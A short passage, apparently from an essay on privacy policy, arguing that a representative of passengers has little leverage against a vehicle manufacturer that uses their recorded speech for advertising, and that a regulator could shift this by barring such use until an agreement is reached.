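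The representative would still be in a weak position. If the talks failed, the old norms would stay in force and the manufacturer could go on listening, so it would have little reason to concede anything. A regulator could change that by barring the manufacturer from using passengers' speech for advertising until it reached an agreement with them.
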